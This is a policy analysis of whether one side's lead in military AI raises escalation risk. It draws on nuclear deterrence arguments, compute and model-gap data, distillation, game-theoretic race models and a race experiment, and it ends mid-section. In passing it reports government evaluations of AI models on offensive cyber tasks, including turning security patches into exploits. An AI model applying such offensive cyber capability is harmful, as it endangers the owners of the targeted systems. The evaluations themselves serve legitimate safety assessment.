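# Escalation risk and the visibility of warning signs when one side leads in military AI

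## What is a decisive military AI advantage, and does anyone hold one?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence reports, pick out targets, steer drones, break into computer networks and advise commanders. Commercial firms build most of the underlying technology, and the strongest of them are American and Chinese. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a large lead in military AI by either one would matter to many more people than their soldiers.

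One worry about such a lead is that it could bring on a war that neither side wanted. Taken apart, the worry has four links:

1. A state or company that is far ahead takes more risks, because it expects to come out on top whatever follows.
2. It discloses less about its capabilities and its failures, because it has more worth stealing and less need to reassure anyone.
3. Rivals then lose the signs that would warn them of a dangerous capability, an accident or an attack, or can no longer read them.
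4. Rivals who cannot read the signs fear the worst, and they misjudge, arm or strike.

Any of these steps could fail even if the others hold. The leading country might become more secretive but remain careful. Satellites might photograph what its government wants to hide. A rival that can't see what the leading country is doing might wait rather than act.

A rival claim reverses the first link. A side with a secure lead has time for another six months of testing, can keep people in charge of its weapons and can admit to accidents, while the side that is falling behind skips precautions to catch up. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, makes a nuclear version of this argument. The more confidence a state has in its second strike (its ability to hit back after a nuclear attack), the less reason it has to put AI into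 its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. This is a deduction from incentives, and the article concedes that evidence on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems is nascent at best. The argument also makes caution depend on security, which a lead may or may not bring. A state with submarines hidden at sea can feel secure while trailing in AI. If the leader's sensors begin to find those submarines, the leader may feel very safe while its rival feels threatened, and the danger could then come from the rival, however cautious the leader is.

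### Three kinds of risk, and some terms

"Taking risks" covers behaviour that can have quite different causes. Development risk is the chance of harm from building or releasing a system with too little safety work. For example, engineers would have to train an algorithm for detecting missile launches on simulated nuclear attacks, because there is no large record of real ones. A government in a hurry could then install it before anyone knew how it behaved with real data.

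Operational risk is the chance of wrongful or uncontrolled harm when armed forces use AI in operations. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko falsely reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors it was a malfunction. Oko didn't use machine learning, but the case shows that a military loses an important check if it removes the officer, or if the officer trusts the system too much, which researchers call automation bias.

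Coercive risk is the chance that threats or force against a rival lead to a wider war. In a 2025 paper on military AI and nuclear escalation, the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI gives the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear weapons. The victim may respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. This can happen without the AI malfunctioning. Better engineering lowers development and operational risk but could raise coercive risk, because a commander is more willing to use a tool that works.

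Escalation means a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict past a line that one side treats as important. It is deliberate if someone intends it and inadvertent otherwise. SIPRI divides unintended escalation into inadvertent escalation, where a state crosses a rival's line without expecting to, and accidental escalation, which follows from a mistaken or unauthorised act. A rival will often struggle to tell these two apart, so "inadvertent" can cover both.

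Transparency is how much of a side's capabilities, intentions and failures outsiders can observe and check. A warning sign is something a rival can observe that changes the probability it gives to a dangerous capability, accident or attack. A side with little transparency can still give off warning signs. For example, *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, estimates the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia partly from satellite images. Huawei cannot easily hide 170 megawatts of equipment, but it can more easily hide what the chips inside are doing.

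### When would a lead be decisive?

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough that its holder could impose its will on rivals without suffering losses it would not accept. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that the United States might ultimately win an all-out war with China and still would not risk one, because it is unwilling to lose a major American city. Against a nuclear-armed state, a lead is decisive only if the leader can defeat retaliation or deter it. To defeat it, the leader could try to destroy the rival's weapons before launch, shoot them down after launch, or cut the links between the rival's leadership and its launch crews. The leader could also deter retaliation by leaving the rival so few weapons that firing them would only invite the rival's own destruction.

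AI could help find mobile missile launchers and submarines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes using drones to follow the launchers and placing sensors in advance along straits that submarines must pass through, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Algorithms would merge the data quickly enough for near-real-time tracking.

Destroying every launcher in an arsenal becomes much harder as the number of launchers grows. If an attacker destroys each launcher with probability *p*, independently of the others, it destroys all *n* launchers with probability *p* to the power *n*. At *p* = 0.99, that is about 90 percent for 10 launchers but only about 37 percent for 100, so even an attacker with a near-perfect weapon would more likely than not leave at least one of the 100 intact. Real failures would not be independent, since a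 breakthrough in tracking might expose every launcher at once, or a good decoy might save most of them. But the effect of numbers fits SIPRI's judgement that large and diverse arsenals will probably stay relatively secure in the near term, while smaller forces such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan may become more vulnerable. Even after locating its targets, an attacker would still need a great many conventional or nuclear weapons to hit those that are hardened and dispersed.

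The same AI capability might be decisive against one nuclear state and far from decisive against another. China falls somewhere in between. According to SIPRI, China is probably building up its nuclear forces partly because of worry about American conventional weapons, which are likely to become more autonomous.

On public evidence, nobody holds a decisive AI advantage over a large nuclear power. AI models have improved a great deal since the SIPRI paper came out in June 2025, but the obstacles it describes are silos, submarines and the weapons needed to hit them, which change more slowly than software.

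Katzke and Futerman add the condition that the gain in military power would have to come as a sudden leap. If it came gradually, other states would build their own systems and keep rough parity, or would see the advantage coming and interfere, perhaps with a preventive attack. They focus on artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, because they think it is the clearest case in which such a leap could happen.

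### A lead in what?

A side can lead in computing power, AI models, fielded military systems, or cyber operations, and the current gaps in these areas differ greatly in size. People often speak of them as a single "AI lead."

The United States has far more AI computing power than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that, since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes for itself. In April, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) had put the Chinese share at just over 5 percent for the end of 2025. The October figure is based on the country where chips ended up, according to customs records, while the April figure covers only what Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

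Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used here as a unit of computing power), which would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Including them would raise the 5 percent figure to between 7 and 8 percent. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their own figures for China as lower bounds because information about its computing infrastructure is so scarce. This is some evidence against the second link of the claim, since the side that is behind in computing power is the more opaque one. But it is only one case, and Chinese secrecy may have nothing to do with who is ahead.

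China will find the gap hard to close with its own factories. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent in 2028 without foreign memory chips. The main obstacle for now is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. The United States could shrink the lead much faster than Huawei can by exporting chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

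Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), rather than any army, held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Not all of that capacity goes into better models, since Epoch AI also finds that the top AI laboratories do not use much of it.

### The gap between models

Outsiders cannot test the models that armed forces keep to themselves. Instead, they usually look at how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's interface. The strongest closed models are American and the leading open ones have mostly been Chinese, so the lag gives an idea of the gap between the two countries, but only a rough one because it leaves out whatever either side has not released.

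In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, or about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers often run open models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse than the originals, which could make the gap look larger than it is.

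The best public evidence on cyber operations comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese firm Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models of February. AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks, one of which required 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it tested fewer networks than short tasks. The networks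 also had no active defenders, so the results are little evidence of how either model would perform against a guarded military system.

Later results look somewhat better for the leader. In October 2026 Epoch AI placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on its cyber index. It is hard to say whether the gap has widened since July, because the two organisations used different tests. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

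Armed forces then have to turn a model into something they can use. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, describes access to frontier models as necessary for an operational edge, but the Pentagon must still integrate, test and deploy them across the force. A laggard that does this well with an older model could field a better weapon than a leader whose newest model is stuck in procurement, and none of the lag figures would show this.

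### Copying

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, yet this advantage seems to put its models only months ahead.

Part of the explanation is distillation, in which developers train a cheaper "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". They need only the teacher's outputs, so this works even when the teacher is closed. Elbaum cites a 2023 demonstration in which Stanford researchers spent $600 to turn Meta's Llama model, which had cost $82,000 to train, into one with comparable skill at following instructions. He blames distillation for much of the narrowing between American and Chinese models. The gap on Arena, a popular leaderboard, fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in the 2026 edition of Stanford's *AI Index*. Export controls on chips do little to prevent distillation, because training the student takes far less computing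 power than training the teacher did.

If copying works this well, rivals can close a lead in models almost as fast as the leader can build it, which counts heavily against a lasting advantage. But the copies may be incomplete. When the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A model trained on another model's outputs can learn only from what those outputs contain, and developers have good reason to keep the most dangerous hacking skills out of them. That would leave the leader with an edge in the skills that matter most to a military, though the evidence so far is thin.

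The risk of being copied also affects how open a leader can be about its capabilities. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaisons inside AI firms and, when they spot a breakthrough, to secure a period of exclusive access before the public release. He would hide the capability for fear of losing the lead. If other leaders think the same way, a fragile lead might produce more secrecy than a secure one.

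### Could a few months be enough?

A four-month lead, though far shorter than the time it takes to build a submarine, can matter if AI capabilities jump during it. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched what closed models had done in February. But Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had appeared in April, and AISI counts them among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. A developer only four months behind therefore still lacked a large advance, and AISI warns that its July result does not predict whether open models will make the same jump.

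If AI progress speeds up, a side that stays the same number of months behind could fall much further behind in capability. Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity already doubles every nine months. Some researchers expect AI systems to take over much of AI research, so that each generation speeds up the development of the next, a process known as an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast of a century's technological progress in a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of ordinary progress.

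The leader would still have to use its lead before rivals caught up. That seems most feasible in cyber operations, where a new capability is software and can be used the same day. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with that ability needs only days. But GLM-5.3 was an open-weight model that anyone could download, so the leader has no monopoly on this ability. Tracking every missile submarine in an ocean would take longer than a few months of better software could provide, because it requires building and laying sensors and refitting ships.

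### Who believes in a decisive advantage?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". That year Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman quote both men as examples of the case for racing. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, to show that a race would still be disastrous.

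The political scientist James Fearon argues, as Rendall and colleagues report, that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other sceptics think any advantage would be short-lived because rivals could copy it through espionage, much as they can through distillation.

Much of this disagreement is about speed. Countermeasures and spying both take time, and an intelligence explosion might not leave rivals any. The evidence so far favours the doubters. Rivals have stayed within months of the frontier, and there is no public evidence that a large nuclear arsenal has lost its ability to retaliate. But nobody has observed a complete intelligence explosion, so this evidence cannot show what would happen in one.

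Rivals may act on their fears before that argument is settled. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same models and reach opposite conclusions about who is stronger, and each could enter a war expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike might make a state quick to attack in a crisis.

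## In models of a technology race, does a bigger lead make the leader more careful?

Game theorists use models to study whether a bigger lead makes the leader more careful, because nobody can rerun a real technology race with a wider gap. They specify what each side can do and what it wants, then look for an equilibrium, which is a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own. The results depend heavily on the assumptions. The models below give different results for how a lead affects the leader, and the difference can usually be traced to a particular assumption. All of them deal with development risk.

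### Trading safety for speed

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system or a new biological weapon. They built on *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in which the best performer always wins, and added an element of luck. The race goes like this:

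1. Each state starts with a capability *x*, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ. It stands for things like wealth and military spending, which a state can't change much during a short race.
2. Each state picks a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1.
3. Its performance is *x* − *s*, so every unit of safety costs a unit of performance.
4. A state that is ahead in performance by *d* wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)), a logistic curve.
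5. The winner builds the technology. It works with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states equally.
6. A successful winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − η. If there is a disaster, both get 0.

The number *m* is race decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 percent if *m* is 10, and almost always if *m* is 100. Race decisiveness is different from a decisive advantage, because *m* describes how likely the better performer is to finish first, whatever the prize is worth.

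Enmity, η, is how much a side loses if its rival wins safely. At η = 0 a state doesn't mind who wins, and at η = 1 it considers a safe victory for its rival as bad as a disaster. Both hostility and high stakes raise enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that even bitter rivals would not cut many corners over a slightly better fighter jet, because losing that race would do them little harm. A technology that promised a decisive military advantage would push η towards 1.

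### When both sides can see the gap

When information is public, each state knows its rival's capability as well as its own. The arithmetic is simplest if *m* grows without limit, so that the better performer always wins. The leader then picks a safety level of Δ/η, capped at 1, where Δ is the gap in capability. The laggard picks (1 − η) times the leader's level.

To see why, take η = 0.9, a leader with capability 1.45 and a laggard with capability 1. The gap is 0.45, so the leader chooses safety of 0.45/0.9 = 0.5 and its performance is 0.95. The laggard could overtake it by dropping its own safety just below 0.05, but then its technology would work only 5 percent of the time, for an average payoff of 0.05. If it lets the leader win, it gets a payoff of 0.1 half of the time, which also averages 0.05, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

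If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, its performance would fall to 0.85. The laggard would then overtake it, because it could win with safety just under 0.15, for a payoff of about 0.15, compared with 0.06 for losing. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that doesn't make it worthwhile for the laggard to gamble.

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
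|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.9 or more | 1 | 0.1 | 0% |

This is the simplest version of the rival claim from the start of the report. The leader takes nearly as much risk as the laggard when it is just ahead, and no risk once it is far enough ahead. Lower enmity also makes the leader more careful. At η = 0.5, a gap of 0.45 would let the leader choose a safety level of 0.9.

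The result depends on the laggard's recklessness being harmless. In the table the laggard always picks very low safety, but it never wins, so it never builds anything. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the loser run dangerous tests too. If the loser's safety counted as much as the winner's and neither side changed its choices, a gap of 0.9 would give overall safety of 0.55, and a 45 percent chance of disaster where there had been none. In simulations with public information, where both sides do change their choices, risk rises steadily as the loser's safety counts for more, partly because each side gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

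The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, fits the model poorly. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who observed that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. The model would have predicted more caution once the project's main rival was out of the race, but it does not account for the momentum of large projects.

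### Is it safer not to know?

If information is private, each state knows only its own capability, so it chooses how safe to be based on that capability and not on the size of its lead. When the better performer always wins, a state with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1. At η = 0.9, a state with capability 0.95 chooses 0.5 whether its rival is far behind or just ahead.

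A strong state is careful here because it is probably winning, while a weak one is probably losing and so gambles. A state's belief about its position can matter more than its real position. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly thought they trailed the Soviet Union.

The average risk of disaster, taken over all possible pairs of capabilities, follows from these choices. At η = 0.9 it comes out as follows:

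| What each state knows | Average risk, μ = 1.44 | Average risk, μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 20% | 0% |
| Only its own (private) | 49.5% | 13.4% |
| Both (public) | 49.5% | 27% |

With capabilities spread between 0 and 3, letting the two states see each other's capabilities doubles the risk. Under public information, the leader cuts corners when the gap is less than 0.9, as it is in 51 percent of pairs. Under private information, the winner cuts corners only if its capability is below 1.9, which means both states must be below 1.9, as they are in only 40 percent of pairs. The cuts are also milder on average under private information.

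As μ grows, the risk falls with both public and private information, but it falls faster with private information because the chance that both capabilities are low shrinks faster than the chance that they are close. At μ = 6, the risk is about 14 percent with public information and 3 percent with private.

Even if the better performer always wins, public information can be less risky than private information. For μ of at least 1 + η, the average risk is η/μ − η²/(3μ²) with public information and (1 + η)²/(3μ²) with private information. Public information is therefore riskier when μ is greater than ((1 + η)² + η²)/(3η). (Emery-Xu and colleagues print (1 + η)³ instead of (1 + η)² in this threshold, which looks like a misprint.) When enmity is mild (η = 0.2) and μ = 1.5, the risk is 13 percent with public information and 21 percent with private. At μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, the values in Emery-Xu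 and colleagues' main illustration, the two risks are practically equal.

Knowing nothing is safest, because a state that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak can't tell whether cutting corners would help. This result has little practical use, since any government serious about such a technology will know something about its own programme.

Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams. With μ = 3 and enmity of 0.9, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 27 to 51 percent with public information, and from 13 to 46 percent with private information. When more teams compete, the leader is more likely to have a close rival. A country may have a large lead over its foreign rival while its own companies, which decide how much testing to do, have almost no lead over one another.

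### What if luck matters more?

At lower values of *m*, giving up safety only slightly improves a state's chance of winning. With public information, two exactly tied states each choose a safety level of 2/(*m*η), capped at 1. At η = 0.9, this is 0.02 when *m* is 100, 0.22 when it is 10, and 0.44 when it is 5. Once *m* falls to about 2.2, safety reaches 1 and even tied states take no risk.

Safety responds more slowly to a fall in *m* when information is private. The chance of winning is most sensitive to performance when the two sides are level. Under public information, close races are the dangerous ones, so a fall in *m* quickly removes the reason to cut corners. Under private information, the danger comes from weak states, which choose low safety without knowing whom they face. Two randomly chosen states usually differ a good deal in strength, so a small change in *m* hardly affects their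 chances of winning or how much safety they choose. Meanwhile, the weaker and more careless side starts to win some races by luck.

With μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, a race is safer when the two sides can see each other if decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous if it is above that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low when nobody yet knows how to build a technology, and rises as the remaining steps become clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain. The United States spent heavily and later carried out the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States also entered the war between 1940 and 1942, so we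 can't use this case to separate the effect of decisiveness from that of fighting Germany.

It is hard to say where AI falls on this scale. The large American lead in computing power has so far produced a lead of only months in models, which suggests that extra resources do not reliably produce results. That could change late in the race, particularly if AI begins to do most of the research.

### A laggard that can still win

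The results change when the laggard might deploy its technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, models a race over many rounds. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every round it has some chance of moving up a level, and it decides whether to deploy or wait. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands better. At level 3 it has mastered the technology, and deployment is safe.

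Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. In one numerical example, deploying the most powerful version a side has carries an 11 percent chance of disaster, while deploying one level below that carries a 1 percent chance. The laggard's most powerful version is level 1, so deploying it carries the 11 percent risk. If the laggard caught up to level 2, it could deploy something just as effective with a 1 percent risk.

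Whether the laggard risks deploying early depends on the level of enmity multiplied by the chance that its cruder version works. If the result is very low, both states wait until they have mastered the technology. If it is moderate, the laggard holds back and a tie is more dangerous than a gap, much as in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. If it is high, the laggard deploys and a gap is more dangerous than a tie.

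In that last case the lead doesn't make the leader more careful either. Tied states would both use the safer version, but a leader facing a desperate laggard uses either the safer version or its most powerful one. The most powerful version can let it win before the laggard causes a disaster. This gives some support to the first step in the worry, though the leader's motive is fear that the laggard will cause an accident, not overconfidence.

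A laggard that is hopelessly behind gives up, and the risk is then often at its lowest. A lead is dangerous when it is large enough to make the laggard desperate but still leaves it a chance. If Chinese developers are only months behind, as the tests in the previous section suggest, and if both governments would hate to lose, the United States and China could be in that range. Nobody has measured the size of the lead or how much each government would hate to lose well enough to be sure.

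Stafford and colleagues also find that better safety work can backfire. With enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent there is an equilibrium in which the laggard holds back, and above 20 percent there is one in which both do. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start using a weapon they had held back. A leader with time for extra testing may respond to the added safety by deploying a more dangerous system.

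These are best-case figures. Where the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous one.

Other work also finds that the laggard takes more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory test, participants who trailed leaned more towards the unsafe option. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either race to superintelligence, at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. When the states are nearly level, both tend to race unless they fear catastrophe enough. With a larger gap, there is a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard takes the opportunity to race. They add that a leader may race too if it is confident that superintelligence is achievable and not very afraid of losing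 control of it. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build it makes pausing more attractive.

### What if being ahead pays by itself?

In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a lead is useful only for winning, so once the leader is sure to win, it can spend the rest of its lead on safety without giving anything up. But a company ahead of its competitors earns more each day because of its lead, so slowing down costs it money.

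In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race between two firms, and they think the model might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. It earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's rises. Safety research advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that threshold, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good.

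There is an equilibrium with some restraint in it, as long as the danger is high enough. The follower always races. The leader races until it is a certain distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. Once the two firms are level, they pause if they are still moderately above the threshold, and after that they advance together at the speed of safety research. (If safety research is too far behind, the leader doesn't pause at all, because waiting would take too long.)

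Whether this equilibrium exists depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the danger is low, racing is too profitable for permanent restraint to hold. If it is high, racing all the way is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both are possible, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect each other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example from this middle range. The leader starts exactly at the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1, and safety research moves at half of the firms' top speed. If the leader races, its future is worth 0.345 times its current rate of profit. If it slows to the speed of safety research and the follower catches up, that value is about 0.370 when the follower then slows down too, but only 0.340 when the follower keeps racing. Whether the leader slows down therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up.

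By the same formulas, with a lead of 0.4 and everything else unchanged, slowing down is worth only about 0.339, even if the follower later shows restraint, compared with 0.345 for racing. The leader slows down only if its lead is below the break-even point of about 0.29, which is the opposite of the pattern in the first table. The benefit of joint restraint begins only when the follower has caught up. A larger lead delays that moment, and the leader's advantage shrinks in the meantime.

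This applies only when the danger is in the middle range. If the danger is high enough, slowing down is better than racing forever, however large the lead is. But it shows that whether a bigger lead makes the leader more careful depends on what the leader wants the lead for. A government that wants to be first to one particular weapon may well treat spare months as time for testing. A company that sells access to its models, or an army that uses its edge every day, gives up some of the lead's benefits if it spends those months testing.

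In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of a leading and a following country, a lead also protects the leader by giving it time to respond, because the follower must first close the gap. A follower that relies little on knowledge spreading from the leader closes the gap faster. So although copying makes a lead hard to keep, it may make a pause less risky for the leader, because a rival that depends on copying has less to copy once the leader stops.

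### Hidden progress

So far, Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see each other's progress. In reality, an AI company may use a model internally for months before anyone outside learns of it. To capture this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the model is hidden from the rival, earns no profits and causes no danger.

Suppose two firms are level and have both been advancing at the speed of safety research, and one secretly speeds up. Its rival notices only after the lag and then starts racing too, but by then the first firm has a lead it can keep. That lead equals the lag multiplied by the difference between full speed and the speed of safety research, so a longer lag makes cheating more tempting.

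The longest lag at which joint restraint is possible again depends on how dangerous the technology is. With the profit figures from the example above and a constant hazard rate whenever a firm is beyond the safety threshold, joint restraint is impossible at any lag if that rate is below 0.5 and possible at any lag if it is 1 or more. At a rate of 0.9, restraint is possible with lags of up to about 0.61 units of time. At 0.6, the limit is about 0.09. The unit of time is arbitrary, but cutting the hazard rate by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6, reduces the longest lag that allows restraint to about a seventh of its previous length.

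Short lags make restraint possible but don't guarantee it. Both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag, so they might still race even if each could see everything the other did. Because the firms start level, the result can't show whether leaders hide more than firms that are behind. But if leading does make a side more secretive, its rivals would have less reason to hold back, even if the leader didn't intend to cheat.

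This seems to contradict Emery-Xu and colleagues, who find that two rivals may take more risks when they can see each other. But the states in their model choose once and can't react afterwards, so they learn only how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up, and the threat of that response keeps both slow. AI companies currently release models every few months and respond to one another, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's setup. A sudden leap to a decisive capability would be closer to a single choice, since the loser might never get to respond.

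The effect of information also depends on whether competitors learn only who is ahead or also get each other's research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models identical AI laboratories that share the risk of catastrophe. When three of them race, they pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. If they all published their findings at once, they would slow to the same pace without a rule, because none of them could get ahead. This is the most extreme alternative to relying on a secure lead for caution, since it removes the lead altogether. The durations depend on an assumed scenario and are not forecasts, and Gan notes that published findings would also reach foreign rivals.

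### A careful developer can still make threats

None of these models measures coercive risk. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the race ends when the winner builds the technology, and a single fixed number, called enmity, represents everything the winner might then do to the loser. The loser can't retaliate, and neither side can attack the other's programme during the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can threaten each other only with more competition.

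The model by Stafford and colleagues comes closest to covering escalation. In it, deploying a technology can mean threatening a rival with a swarm of drones or attacking its banks, and a disaster can be an unintended nuclear war. But the chance of disaster depends only on how well a state understands its own technology, so a state that has mastered a weapon can use it without any risk of disaster.

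A real rival could treat a weapon that works perfectly as a threat to its survival. A government with a secure lead might test a new cyberweapon for another year, remove every fault, and then issue an ultimatum it would never have dared to make without the weapon.

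## How do people and AI models behave when they are ahead in experiments and wargames?

In the models above, states and firms always work out their best move. Real people may panic, copy each other or get overconfident, so researchers have tested people, and more recently AI models, in simulated races and crises. The experiment below deals with development risk, and the wargames add threats and force, which are missing from the earlier models.

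### A race for two pounds

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online, paired them with strangers and asked each of them to run a company in a technology race. The rules were as follows:

1. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps.
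2. Unsafe also pays more on the spot. Two Safe players get 1 unit each and two Unsafe players get 2 each. If the choices differ, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
3. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it has a 20 percent chance of ending.
4. The player with more steps wins 100 units, worth £2. Tied players get 50 each.
5. A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything it earned in the race. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Tied players run the same risk.

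In the 90 percent group, a player who chose Unsafe half the time and won would have a 45 percent chance of losing everything. Each player could see the other's past choices, earnings, risk and progress in the race.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, which they measured by offering a choice of six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held up. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups, and appetite for risk made no detectable difference. The researchers later added the 10 percent group, where the figure was 64 percent. (One figure caption gives this difference the wrong way round, apparently by mistake.)

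After these failures, an analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people looked at how players responded to the state of the race. The clearest pattern was imitation. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

The effect of being ahead is much less clear. In the simplest regression that includes a player's position, a bigger lead is associated with slightly more Unsafe choices (coefficient +0.106, marginally significant). When the regression also accounts for the player's first-round choice, the coefficient falls to +0.065 and could easily be due to chance.

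The claim that a lead makes players more careful comes from a larger regression, which lets the effect of a lead depend on both players' previous choices. When both had just chosen Safe, the coefficient is −0.296 with a p-value of 0.048, so a result at least this strong would occur by chance just under 5 percent of the time if leads made no difference. When the regression leaves out the first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and the p-value is 0.113. The usual cutoff is 0.05, so only the first result is statistically significant. The finding is also exploratory, and researchers who try several regressions are more likely to find one that meets the cutoff.

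Adding up the coefficients from the version that passes gives the effect of a lead in all four situations:

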